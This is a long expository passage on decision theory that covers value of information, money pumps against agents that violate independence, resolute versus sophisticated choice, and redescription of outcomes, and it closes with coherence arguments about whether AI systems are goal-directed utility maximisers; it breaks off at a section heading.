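In Good's argument, an agent must choose one of several acts and can first learn the answer to some question. Learning the answer lets the agent pick the best act for that answer, instead of a single act for all the possible answers. It could still pick the same act whatever the answer, so its expected utility can't go down, and it goes up if some answer would lead the agent to do something better.

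The theorem requires that the information be free in every way the agent cares about, and that getting it not affect the events that the acts' outcomes depend on. A spy who opens a letter may alert the sender, so might do better to leave it sealed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions. Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it learns, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents who learn from uncertain evidence.

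The proof also assumes that the value of a plan is the average of its values under the different answers. This is true for expected utility but not for the agent in the running example. Suppose this agent must choose between L1 and L2, and somebody offers to tell it first whether its ticket is one of the 89 or one of the 11. If it learns that its ticket is one of the 11, it will prefer R to S and so choose L2. If its ticket is one of the 89, it gets a million either way. The agent therefore declines the information, because accepting it leads to L2, worth 0.992, while staying ignorant lets it choose L1, worth 1.

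The agent would refuse the information even if it came with $10,000. L2 plus $10,000 is worth 0.999 to the agent, slightly less than a sure million. It would need a little over $11,000 to accept. Yet if it took the information and the $10,000 and then chose L1, it would have $1.01M on every ticket. Briggs's example against Buchak has this structure, with a bonus attached to the information.

The running agent doesn't dislike information as such. It would gladly accept an offer to reveal whether its ticket is the one that pays nothing under L2, because it would then choose L1 if it had that ticket and L2 otherwise. That gives it a 10% chance of $5M and $1M in all other cases, which is worth 1.012. It avoids the cruder information only because of the choice it would make after learning it.

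Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads to some situation in which the agent avoids information. In *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (1989), the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel observes that Wakker's defence of independence addresses a particular set-up, in which multiplying out the probabilities of a compound lottery gives a simple one. This set-up again assumes reduction. The recursive version of the agent in the running example would accept the information about the 89 tickets, because it values the resulting two-stage lottery at 1.010.

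Recursive agents can have a different reason to avoid information, since they may care whether a risk resolves gradually or all at once. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, starts from experiments in which people seem more averse to risks that resolve gradually, and connects a preference for learning everything at once with Allais-type behaviour in recursive agents. The recursive running agent has the opposite preference in the ticket tree, where it prefers L2 in two stages to L2 in one.

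Buchak defends the agent who refuses the information in the same way she defends the one who pays. A sophisticated agent can't decide now what its later self will do with the information, so "take the bonus and keep L1" isn't one of its options, whereas a resolute agent can do this and does so.

The two cases do seem to differ, since the agent who refuses the bonus has only forgone a benefit. Gustafsson's unexploitability principle rules out only agents who end up with less than they would have had by declining every offer, and this agent did decline. But the distinction depends on where the agent starts. If it begins with $990,000 and refuses an offer of $10,000 to enter the ticket tree, the choices and the final sums are the same as when it begins with $1 million and pays $10,000 to leave. Yet it counts as exploited only in the second case.

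Gustafsson draws the line there because in some problems with an infinite series of trades, even clearly rational agents end up with less than they could have had, so forgoing a benefit can't always be a sign of irrationality. But the ticket tree has no infinite series, and his 2020 paper suggests limiting prospect guidance to finite problems for much the same reason. In finite problems, it is hard to see why the presence of an exploiter should matter so much. If the running agent is at fault, it is because another plan would have left it richer on every ticket, and this is equally true of the agent who turned down the bonus.

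### Information about the Ellsberg urn

People who dislike unknown odds can have the same problem. Suppose that an Ellsberg chooser must bet on either "black or yellow" or "red or yellow", and somebody offers to say first whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chooser must pick between red and black, and will pick red because the number of black balls is unknown. The chooser therefore ends up with "red or yellow" after accepting the offer, but would have picked "black or yellow" without the information, because its chance of winning is known to be two in three. A sophisticated Ellsberg chooser will therefore ask not to be told.

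In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used consequences like this one to argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as a rational response to unknown odds. They argued that anyone who does so must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that nobody can combine a dislike of unknown odds with both dynamic consistency and separability, but that having two of the three is good enough.

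Siniscalchi's reply explains why the refusal can be reasonable. Someone who keeps separability and expects to change their mind can choose to stay ignorant instead of making a binding promise, and paying a little to do so is no stranger than paying for any other kind of commitment. If the same person kept dynamic consistency instead, they would be sensitive to sunk costs, because after learning that the ball isn't yellow they would have to bet on black to follow a plan in which yellow also won.

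Gustafsson notes one technical difference between Al-Najjar and Weinstein's cases and his own pump for Ellsberg choosers. In their cases, the agent may still have choices to make after following backward induction, so a defender of Ellsberg's choices can question whether the agent should trust its later judgement. In his pump, the agent pays before the coin toss and has nothing left to decide. The defender then has to say either that the payment is reasonable or that the agent should have stuck to a plan.

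## Sticking to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) held that such an agent should stick to its plan. A sophisticated agent takes its later choice as given and plans around it, whereas McClennen's resolute agent thinks it can settle that choice now. The resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability.

### What the resolute agent gains

The agent in the running example can be sophisticated or resolute. At the start, a copy of either kind ranks keeping the whole million first. As before, the sophisticated copy pays $10,000 to leave the ticket tree, while the resolute copy keeps the whole million.

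McClennen also needs to explain why the agent should still follow the plan when one of the 11 tickets comes up. According to the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wants a plan that the agent can defend both when it makes the plan and when it acts on it. He argues that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. In this tree, the resolute copy is better off even when one of the 11 tickets comes up, because it holds $1M and the sophisticated copy holds $990,000.

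This depends on the price of the exit, though. If leaving costs $20,000, the sophisticated copy stays in and accepts the swap. When one of the 11 tickets comes up, the sophisticated copy gets R, worth 1.848, while the resolute copy gets S, worth 1. The resolute copy still gets the prospect that both copies ranked first at the start, but its later self is now worse off as a result.

The same thing happens in an example of McClennen's that Lotito works through. An agent has a 34% chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Otherwise it gets nothing. Before the draw, it can instead take a lottery with a 34% chance of paying $2,401 that otherwise pays $1. The agent would take the sure $2,400 over the gamble if those were its only options, but at the start it likes a 33% chance of $2,500 best.

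The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the $2,400, so it leaves for the lottery with the extra dollar. The resolute agent stays and takes the gamble, and does better by its initial standard. But whenever the resolute agent reaches the choice, the sophisticated agent has $2,401 for sure, which the resolute agent would by then prefer to the gamble. Nobody has exploited the sophisticated agent either, since no other plan beats its lottery on every draw. So McClennen's argument is strongest against money pumps, where the earlier and later selves both gain from the plan.

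### Machina and the risks already borne

Machina reaches the same behaviour without appealing to resolve. An expected-utility maximiser can forget about a branch once it closes, because each branch adds a separate amount to the total. Machina thinks other agents shouldn't forget closed branches. In a line that Lotito quotes, Machina describes a risk that an agent has run as gone "in the sense of having been consumed" rather than in the sense of being irrelevant.

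To apply this to the running agent, keep the 89 tickets in the calculation and ask what sure sum x, paid on the other 11 tickets, would be as good as R. For sums below $1M, the answer solves

u(x) + 0.89² × (1 − u(x)) = 0.9925,

where the right-hand side is the value of L2. This gives u(x) = 0.964, so x is about $929,000. By itself, R would be worth $3.4M to the agent. After the agent has run the risk of the first draw, R is worth less than the million in hand, so the agent declines because it prefers to. It needs no willpower.

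Economists who model sophisticated choice make a different assumption from Machina's. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains that Edi Karni and Zvi Safra apply the same preference function before and after the draw, while Machina derives the later preferences from the earlier ones by conditioning on the risks already borne.

Machina's and McClennen's agents make the same choices as long as their memory works. If each forgets its plan but still remembers the 89 tickets, Machina's agent declines R as before, while McClennen's accepts it because it no longer has a plan to stick to.

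*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant* argues that closed branches should not count. Where an earlier branch seems to affect a later choice, it attributes the effect to something other than the agent's attitude to risk, such as an outside commitment or a choice node missing from the tree. For instance, someone might turn down R because she promised her family not to gamble. The agent in the running example has made no such promise and its tree is complete, so the 89 tickets must be its only reason for refusing R.

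### Six accounts of resoluteness

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice sounds plausible only until somebody spells out how it works. He finds six accounts in the literature. Here is what each implies when one of the 11 tickets comes up and the running agent has planned to decline R:

| Gustafsson's name for it | What happens at the choice node |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent prefers R but declines it anyway |
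| Revision | Adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so it now prefers S |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan left the agent unable to accept R |
| Second-order | The agent prefers R, but a higher-level preference for being steadfast makes it decline |
| Fine-grained | The agent prefers "S, having kept to the plan" to "R, having broken it" |
| Conservative | The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to; it prefers R, so it accepts |

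His objection to the counter-preferential account is that a final outcome already includes everything the agent cares about. Any reason to follow the plan should therefore be reflected in the agent's preferences. If the agent still prefers R after taking those reasons into account, it would be irrational to decline R.

The philosopher David Gauthier has defended this kind of choice by arguing that an agent who follows the plan does better than it would have without one. In the ticket tree, it gets $1M instead of $990,000. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason before the draw. But by the time the agent reaches the choice node, the alternative has changed from $990,000 to R, which the agent prefers to the $1M.

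### Must an agent follow its preferences between gambles?

Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a better reply. Instrumental rationality is taking good means to one's ends, so Thoma asks which of an agent's attitudes determine its ends.

If the agent's ends are its preferences between the prospects still open to it, then taking R serves them, and it doesn't matter that this spoils an earlier plan. Suppose instead that its ends are its preferences between the prospects it faced at the start. It still has these preferences after the draw, so declining R serves its ends and taking R doesn't. Thoma suggests that Machina may have something like this second view in mind. An agent with both kinds of ends would need to compromise between them, but it would have no reason to change its preferences to remove the conflict.

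Both views count an attitude to gambles as an end in itself, and Thoma thinks this leaves almost no choice under risk open to criticism. Someone might want certainty so much that they choose a sure outcome over a lottery in which every prize is better. If certainty is one of their ends, they have made no mistake. So a critic who says the running agent is wrong to pay $10,000 has to assume that only outcomes are ends and that gambles are a means to them.

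But on that assumption, rationality permits a wide range of choices. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and likes every cookie equally. It seems fine for the Cookie Monster either to give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win it 100 or to keep them, although it would not be fine to give up 99 for the same toss. If either choice is fine, the Cookie Monster can also choose against whichever preference it happens to have. By the same reasoning, the running agent may decline R even though it prefers R. It then avoids the loss without adopting preferences that satisfy independence.

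This wouldn't excuse everyone who goes against a preference. In cases of temptation, such as Hammond's potential addict, the person's preferences between outcomes change, so keeping to the plan means acting against their current ends. The agent in the running example, by contrast, always prefers more money to less.

Thoma's reply shows that the running agent can escape the pump, but it supports turning down R less than it first seems to, because she rules out extreme caution. An agent with the running agent's utilities would decline R in a one-off choice only if its risk function were about r(p) = p^8.5. It would then value an even chance of a gain at less than 0.3% of the gain, which looks extreme. Thoma could answer that the agent should be judged on its whole plan, since r(p) = p² is cautious enough to favour L1 over L2.

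Her view also allows an easier solution, in which the agent refuses to pay for the exit and then accepts the swap. This goes against its preferences only at the start, and only slightly, because paying would leave it with $990,000 and L2 is worth about $985,000 to it. It would then make the same choices as the expected-utility agent throughout the tree.

In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) discusses a related position from Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023). Andreou agrees that rational agents don't foreseeably end up with prospects that are plainly bad by their own standards, but she thinks disorderly preferences, such as cyclic ones, can still be rational. To hold both views, she has to deny that rational agents always act on such preferences.

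### Changing the preference or removing the option

Gustafsson responds briefly to the revision account. If an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid paying, he argues, that suggests something was wrong with its original preferences. He mentions evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, and says that those who change their preferences to avoid it seem to have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument.

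For independence, though, it isn't clear what they have learned. The agent in the running example can drop its preference for R over S in this one tree and keep its preferences for L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, which together still violate independence. Instead, it has given up ranking S and R the same way whatever happened earlier.

His other objection applies to both revision and constraint. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these are different options. Likewise, going on in the ticket tree is different from going on and also changing or binding yourself. The second option needs its own branch, so an agent that uses it no longer faces the original problem. Using that branch can also cost something, and if binding costs the running agent more than $10,000, the agent will pay for the exit instead.

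McClennen's defenders can reply that making up your mind isn't like finding a rope. Decision trees don't normally have a separate branch for deciding, and nobody adds one for the sophisticated agent's deliberations. They can also question the example with the added cost, since if keeping to the plan would take $15,000 worth of effort, an agent that pays $10,000 to avoid it has made a sensible purchase. Gustafsson would say that the agent could still have declined R for free, without changing itself first. Briggs and Buchak have the same disagreement about which plans are available.

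The constraint account also gets human abilities wrong. Someone who has firmly decided to skip dessert can still eat it. This objection seems hard to answer for anyone who defends resolute choice in people, but McClennen doesn't need to answer it, because his agent keeps to its plan by choice.

### Caring about the plan

The second-order account fails as a separate view. The axioms of expected utility apply to an agent's preferences all things considered. If the running agent wants to be steadfast, that desire is already part of those preferences, and either it is strong enough for the agent to prefer S or it isn't. A defender can at best include the desire in the description of the outcomes, which gives the fine-grained account.

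Gustafsson concedes that describing outcomes this way can block a money pump. But he thinks a rational agent wouldn't care about such things for their own sake, because merely having decided to do something is no reason to do it, and whatever you could have had earlier is a sunk cost. Caring specifically about not being pumped doesn't help either. Once the running agent has passed the exit without paying, it can't be pumped whatever it does later, so this concern gives it no reason to decline R.

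The obvious reply is that people do care about keeping to their plans, and the philosopher Robert Nozick argued against always ignoring sunk costs. Gustafsson admits that restricting what people may rationally care about departs from a purely formal decision theory. The restriction also makes the money-pump argument easier to resist, because an argument from consistency should work whatever the agent wants, and this one now depends on a view about which wants are reasonable. The agent in the running example can't make this reply, however, because it cares only about money.

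Gustafsson cites Machina as a source for the fine-grained account, and part of his response concerns Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. But in Lotito's presentation of Machina's theory, the outcomes are still just sums of money, and only the way the agent values them at the choice node has changed. Machina's agent doesn't have to care about its plan, so the objection that plans aren't worth caring about doesn't apply to his theory. Separability itself excludes his agent, but Gustafsson states it as a principle about which options are rational at a node, and someone who sides with Machina rejects that principle from the outset.

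The conservative account can't help the agent in the running example, which strictly prefers R, but it is more useful for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B and isn't indifferent between them either. It turns down B to keep A, then gets the chance to swap A for a slightly worse version of B. If the agent sticks to its plans unless it prefers not to, it will keep A.

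Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in making the swap at that point. The agent's only reason for not planning to end up with the worse version was that it could have had B, and now it can't. That seems right, but swapping doesn't have to be irrational for the agent to avoid the loss. The agent avoids it if it is allowed to keep A and can predict that it will. This doesn't show that every rational agent with such gaps would avoid the loss.

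### Turning down $3.4 million

If one of the 11 tickets comes up, the resolute agent has $1M and turns down R. A second agent with the same preferences between lotteries, who was simply given $1M, accepts the same offer. Neither can receive anything from the other 89 tickets, so what does the resolute agent gain by giving up R?

The way its choice depends on those tickets makes this worse. If the agent compares whole plans, it declines R only when the 89 tickets would each have paid between about $332,000 and $1.09M. If they would have paid less, it takes the gamble because it had less to protect. If they would have paid more, it also takes the gamble, because R raises its chance of getting at least that larger sum from 89% to 99%, and it cares a great deal about increases in probability so close to certainty. So if the agent couldn't remember whether a prize it had already missed was $1M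 or $1.1M, it wouldn't know whether to accept a gamble worth millions by itself.

On the other hand, the resolute agent hasn't changed its mind about anything. While turning down R, it still prefers L1 to L2, and it would advise an agent like itself to decline the swap in the ticket tree. It has paid nobody, and it ends up with the prospect it ranked first.

Gustafsson's intuition seems stronger here, at least for sums this large. But the money pump can't support it, because this agent avoids the pump. The complaint is that the agent has no good reason to decline when it does, and someone who thinks past risks matter will disagree.

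### Binding a machine

A designer can make a machine stick to a plan that a person might abandon. Suppose a company builds an agent to manage some of its money, gives it the same preferences as the agent in the running example, and programs it so that it can't accept the swap. The machine enters the ticket tree, doesn't take the exit, and ends up with $1M.

Some of Gustafsson's objections don't apply here. The machine is unable to deviate in the ordinary sense of "unable". It also never chooses to bind itself, because the designer bound it before the tree began. So its tree isn't missing a branch for that choice, where an exploiter could attach a cost. Gustafsson can still say that this isn't the original problem, in which the agent was free to accept R.

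None of this justifies the machine's preferences, because the company's preferences determine the policy. When the company sets the policy, it makes a single choice between L1, L2 and a sure $990,000, and violating independence costs nothing in a single choice. A cautious company would pick L1. A company that wanted the highest average return would program the same machine to accept the swap, since L2 pays the most on average.

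If the machine itself still ranks R above S, it is safe only while the restriction holds. If a software update removes the restriction, and the machine knows this and chooses in the sophisticated way, it will pay for the exit again. Gustafsson judges preferences by what they would force an agent to do in any possible situation, so restricting one machine protects its owner's money but doesn't show that the preferences are rational.

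A designer could also build a machine that has no separate ranking of S and R for the lock to override, only a policy that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. Updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything, are one proposed example. Such a machine is close to Machina's agent. Being able to build it shows that a machine can violate independence without having to pay for the exit, which matters for predicting what machines will do. It doesn't show that violating separability is rational.

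### Finding a plan to stick to

The designer still has to work out which policy to install. Jaffray made an early attempt to do this without comparing every complete plan. His procedure was meant for software that helps people make decisions, and it treats a plan as a form of cooperation between a person's successive selves. In game theory, sophisticated choice is the recommended approach for selves that won't cooperate. Jaffray points out that one person's selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other, so cooperation should be easier for them than for strangers.

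The procedure works like this:

1. Choose several sets of positive weights for the possible events, and treat each set as if it were a probability distribution.
2. For each set, find the plan with the highest expected gain. Backward induction does this quickly, because expected gains satisfy separability. None of the resulting plans is dominated.
3. Discard every branch that none of these plans uses.
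4. Work backwards through what remains. The self at each node chooses according to its own preferences, but only among continuations that keep the whole plan undominated.

A tree with 30 separate yes-or-no offers has more than a billion complete plans, but with 20 sets of weights the second step would take only about 600 comparisons. However, the procedure considers only the plans it has generated, so it can miss the one the agent would like best.

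It may also require too much of the later selves. Jaffray doubts that they would accept any sacrifice, however large, to avoid a dominated plan, so he has each self accept a continuation only if its value is at most a fixed amount below that of the best continuation the self knows it can enforce. The procedure can then fail, because every undominated plan may be unacceptable to at least one self.

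In the ticket tree, the later self would have to accept S, worth 1, instead of R, worth 1.848. It will agree only if the limit is at least 0.848, which is most of the value of the million. With a lower limit, it insists on R, and the agent ends up with L2, as it does under Jaffray's simpler rule of justifiable choice.

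## What counts as an outcome

We stipulated that the agent in our running example cares only about money, so its Allais choices violate independence. People who make the same choices may also care about other things, such as how they came to win or lose. The Allais table omits these concerns because it lists only sums of money. The fine-grained account of resolute choice added concerns of this kind to the outcomes. Defenders of expected utility do this more widely, arguing that apparent violators obey independence once their outcomes include everything that matters to them.

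### Giving up a sure million

Both L2 and L4 can leave the chooser with nothing. Someone who loses with L2 could have had a million for certain, while someone who loses with L4 would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose a person minds this difference a lot and has the following utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| $5M | 1.2 |
| $1M | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, after giving up a sure million | −2 |

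The expected utility of L2 is 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99, just below L1's 1. The expected utility of L4 is 0.12, just above L3's 0.11. So this person makes both Allais choices while maximising expected utility.

How bad the disappointment has to be depends on the other utilities. Here, a utility below −1 would be enough. If $5M had a utility of 2.236, as it does for the agent in the running example, the disappointment would need a utility below about −11.4. Losing would then have to hurt more than eleven times as much as a million would help, which is harder to believe.

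*On The Independence Axiom* uses the same idea to argue against the axiom. It defends choosing L1 partly on the grounds that L2 might leave you with nothing "while knowing you could have had a certain million", and concludes that violating independence is rational. But if that knowledge is part of the outcome, the chooser hasn't violated independence. So two people could fully agree about what the chooser wants and why, but disagree about whether the choices violate the axiom.

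### The mother and the treat

Machina's example of the mother is a stronger case for redescription because it doesn't depend on disappointment. In the version from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving the treat to Ben, but she would rather toss a fair coin to decide than choose either child herself.

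If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the toss gives each a probability of one half, so its expected utility lies halfway between theirs and can't be higher than both. The mother's preference for the toss also violates independence. She prefers Ben getting the treat to Abbie getting it, so independence requires her to prefer giving it to Ben for sure over tossing the coin.

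Few people would call her irrational, though. She cares about fairness, so how a child comes to get the treat is part of the outcome. Suppose giving it directly to Abbie has utility 1, giving it directly to Ben has utility 1.1, and either child getting it by a fair toss has utility 2. The toss then has an expected utility of 2, so she maximises expected utility by choosing it.

The longer description also explains why she stops after one toss. Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abbie should get the treat. If only the recipient mattered and the mother ignored the first toss, she would toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abbie. She would do the same after tails, so she would never hand over the treat. But if fairness is part of the outcome, she has no reason to toss again, because the first toss already made the choice fair.

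Philosophers have used redescription well beyond these two cases. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines how it performs on the Allais choices, Ellsberg's urn and Amartya Sen's counterexamples to the idea that choices from larger sets can be reduced to comparisons between pairs. An earlier paper, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020), discusses a book by the philosopher Richard Bradley that largely endorses redescription and develops a new version of it for Ellsberg's urn.

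### When nobody learns the result

Disappointment can't explain every Allais choice. Schwarz imagines someone near the end of life choosing between lotteries like Allais's. The draw will happen after the chooser's death, and the money will go to their children, who will never learn that there was a lottery. Nobody can feel disappointed, but a chooser who likes predictable results might still make the Allais choices.

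Schwarz's answer is to include the risk itself in the outcome. Anyone who takes L2 has run a risk they could have avoided, and a risk-averse person cares about that. L3 and L4 are both risky, so anyone choosing between them has no safe option to turn down. Since a person who takes L2 runs the risk whatever they draw, it has to lower the value of every prize in L2, including the five million. With the utilities above, L2 would be worth 1.01 without any disappointment, so a penalty of just over 0.01 on each prize is enough to make L1 better.

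The same method can make even the running agent look like an expected-utility maximiser. In a blog post, Schwarz credits the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with showing in 2015 how to rephrase Buchak's theory so that it keeps the ordinary expected-utility rule but changes the utilities. One way to do this for the running agent is to move the effect of the risk function into the utility of each prize. In L2, the agent gives the $5M a weight of 0.10² = 0.01, a tenth of its probability. To get the same total with the true probabilities, we cut the utility of the $5M in L2 to a tenth of its original value, which is 0.224. We also raise the utility of the $1M in L2 to 1.09, because its weight is 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701 and its probability is only 0.89. The expected utility of L2 is then 0.10 × 0.224 + 0.89 × 1.09 = 0.992, as before.

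But in L3, the same million would have a utility of only 0.11, and the five million in L2 would be worth less than the one million in L1. These utilities match the running agent's choices but not what it wants, because it always values five million more than one million. Redescribing the outcomes therefore can't defend the running agent against the charge of violating independence, though it might defend a person who makes the same choices for other reasons.

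Schwarz still prefers to keep the simple rule and put limits on the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli call this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and admits that they may be right.

### Too many outcomes or too few

If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, redescribing the outcomes can stop any set of choices from violating transitivity or independence. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just the three cities. But we could count "Cardiff, having turned down Bangkok" and "Cardiff, having turned down Amsterdam" as different outcomes, and split the other two cities in the same way. There are then six outcomes, each of which appears in only one of the three choices, so there is no cycle. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation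 of the Outcomes*, credits the philosopher John Broome with pointing out that redescription can make such requirements vacuous.

If outcomes include only money or other goods, the axiom does rule out some preferences, but one of them is the mother's preference for tossing a coin. Economists often accept this limit for good reasons. Schwarz explains that if consumers maximise the expected utility of material goods, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, economists can derive results such as the law of demand. Those results can be useful even if the assumption is only roughly true. But a theory of rationality has a serious defect if it counts someone as irrational for being fair.

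Broome proposed a middle way in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It seems rational to prefer a fair allocation to an unfair one, so the two count as different outcomes and the mother obeys independence. The traveller still has only three outcomes, one for each city, because it doesn't seem rational to care, for its own sake, whether the city you turned down was Bangkok or Amsterdam. The traveller's preferences are therefore cyclic.

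However, the axioms can't determine which preferences are rational. In the case of the draw after the chooser's death, they leave open whether it is rational to care about having run an avoidable risk when nobody will ever feel anything about it. Schwarz sees nothing incoherent in a desire for predictability. Gustafsson, who dismisses missed options as sunk costs, would probably disagree. On Schwarz's view, the dying person obeys independence and is rational, whereas on the opposite view the dying person violates independence and is irrational. Both sides can accept the axiom, because they disagree about what is worth caring about.

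Broome thinks decision theory can't avoid this question. Many philosophers hold a moderate view, inspired by David Hume, that rationality requires consistent preferences but doesn't tell anyone what to want. Broome argues that without limits on what people may rationally prefer, even transitivity rules nothing out, so the moderate view ends up permitting any preferences. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory takes the agent's own representation of the problem as given. The theory assumes that this representation captures everything relevant to the agent and doesn't assess whether it is legitimate.

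This reply works when we have some other way to find out what the agent cares about. If the traveller says only the destination matters, we can't invent six outcomes. Schwarz makes a similar point about using expected utility to explain behaviour. No behaviour contradicts the theory by itself, but many scientific theories can only be tested together with other assumptions, and here we often have good evidence for those assumptions because we know something about people's aims. For example, players at the world chess championship want to win, so a player who gives away a queen for nothing has probably made a mistake.

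Detailed outcomes also cause a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which was supposed to support expected utility. Their method measures the mother's utilities by asking her to compare lotteries between outcomes. One outcome is now "Abbie gets the treat without any chance process", and another is the same for Ben. A lottery between them would have to be a chance process whose results didn't come about by chance, which is logically impossible. Schwarz concludes that either completeness or most of the other axioms become very implausible. He sees this as a real drawback, since it removes both a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

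In the 1960s, Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative that avoids impossible lotteries by using preferences between propositions. "Abbie or Ben gets the treat directly" is a consistent proposition, and a person's attitude to it depends on how likely they think each possibility is. But preferences between such propositions are even further removed from choices an observer could see.

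### Any policy maximises something

An observer may have little evidence about an AI system except its behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) shows that an observer can learn little from behaviour if outcomes can be whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. For any policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation, we can define a utility function that gives the agent one point each time it follows the policy and zero otherwise. The policy earns the most points possible, so it maximises this utility function.

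For example, a trading program starts with an apple and two coins. At each of two steps, it can keep its fruit or pay a coin to swap an apple for a pear or a pear for an apple. Its policy is to swap every time.

| First step | Second step | Final holdings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swap | Apple, no coins | 2 |
| Swap | Keep | Pear, one coin | 1 |
| Keep | Swap | Pear, one coin | 1 |
| Keep | Keep | Apple, two coins | 0 |

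The program pays two coins to end up with the apple it started with. If it wants fruit and coins, that is a textbook money pump. But on Shah's utility function it has done as well as it possibly could, and keeping everything would have been the worst plan. (If some actions could end the run early, the function would also have to give no points after the first departure from the policy, so that the program couldn't gain by departing once and collecting points for longer.)

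The same construction covers every agent, including the sophisticated running agent, which gets a point for paying $10,000 to leave the ticket tree. The coherence argument is about agents that can't be described as maximising expected utility, and no such agents exist if utility can depend on whole histories.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still constrains an agent that chooses between lotteries over fixed outcomes. Shah argues that an observer who sees an agent choose only one history over another has no lotteries to test. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences between histories, and the observer can easily rank the chosen history first.

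Shah argues that we can't infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it is intelligent. In his post, he leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons. Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

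### Utility over final states

One reply to Shah is that nobody meant utility over whole histories. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) says that coherence concerns whether a system maximises utility over something specific, and proves a result in which utility depends only on the final state.

The setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. The agent's policy can depend only on the time and the current state. Only the state at a fixed final time has value.

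The theorem shows that if utility depends only on the final state, some policies can be optimal only when all final states are equally good. The simplest example is never moving in a world where the agent can reach every state from every other. If staying put is optimal when the agent starts in state A, no state is better than A. The same holds for every other starting state, so all the states are equally good.

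The general proof uses inconsistent choices. For example, a robot can reach both the kitchen and the office from either the hallway or the lobby. At noon, it would go to the kitchen if it were in the hallway, but to the office if it were in the lobby.

1. If going from the hallway to the kitchen is optimal, then being in the kitchen is at least as good as being in the office.
2. If going from the lobby to the office is optimal, then being in the office is at least as good as being in the kitchen. So the two are equally good.
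3. The value of being in a room at this point is just the value of the best final state the robot can reach from there. If the robot would go on from the kitchen to end in state X, and from the office to end in state Y, then X and Y must be equally good.

Other inconsistencies may show that Y and Z are equally good, and so on. If these equalities connect all the final states, the only utility function that fits the policy gives every final state the same utility. If they don't, we can group the final states that are equally good and rank the groups by the policy's remaining choices. The policy then maximises a utility function that gives some final states higher utility than others.

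The proof doesn't involve an exploiter, so the usual objection that nobody will really try to money-pump the agent doesn't apply. Wentworth and Lorell also say that the theorem extends to nearly optimal policies if "equally good" is replaced with "almost equally good". They accept that if rewards at earlier steps are allowed, any policy is optimal for some objective. A system that violates their condition may therefore still be maximising short-term objectives, but it isn't mainly steering towards a distant result.

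The theorem doesn't rule out even the trading program's behaviour, because an agent that wanted to end up with as few coins as possible would also swap every time. To call the behaviour a mistake, we have to add the assumption that the program would rather keep its coins.

The content of the theorem also depends on how much a state records. In the robot example, the kitchen is the same state whether the robot came from the hallway or the lobby. If each state included the robot's full history, these would be two different states. No two states would lead to the same next state, so the policy could never make inconsistent choices between the same options. Shah's points would then be a function of the final state, and every policy would again be optimal for some utility function. Limiting utility to final states therefore helps only if the states leave out most of the history.

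Wentworth and Lorell stress that the theorem involves no uncertainty, which is its most important limit for independence. Without chance, the running agent always takes the largest sum it can get, just as the expected-utility agent does. Wentworth and Lorell say that random transitions between states would be easy to add, but that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof. Even with random transitions, the theorem would need a rule for valuing a gamble between final states. Averaging the states' utilities would assume what the running agent rejects.

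A commenter in the discussion of *A simple toy coherence theorem* accuses people of switching between two claims. One is that a capable system can be represented as a utility maximiser, which is hard to deny. The other is that it will look like a maximiser relative to some limited set of outcomes or resources, which is more alarming and needs its own argument. Broome's principle can't provide that argument, because it concerns which differences an agent may rationally care about. Predicting what an AI system will do requires knowing which differences actually affect its choices.

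## Three proposed alternatives and whether they violate independence

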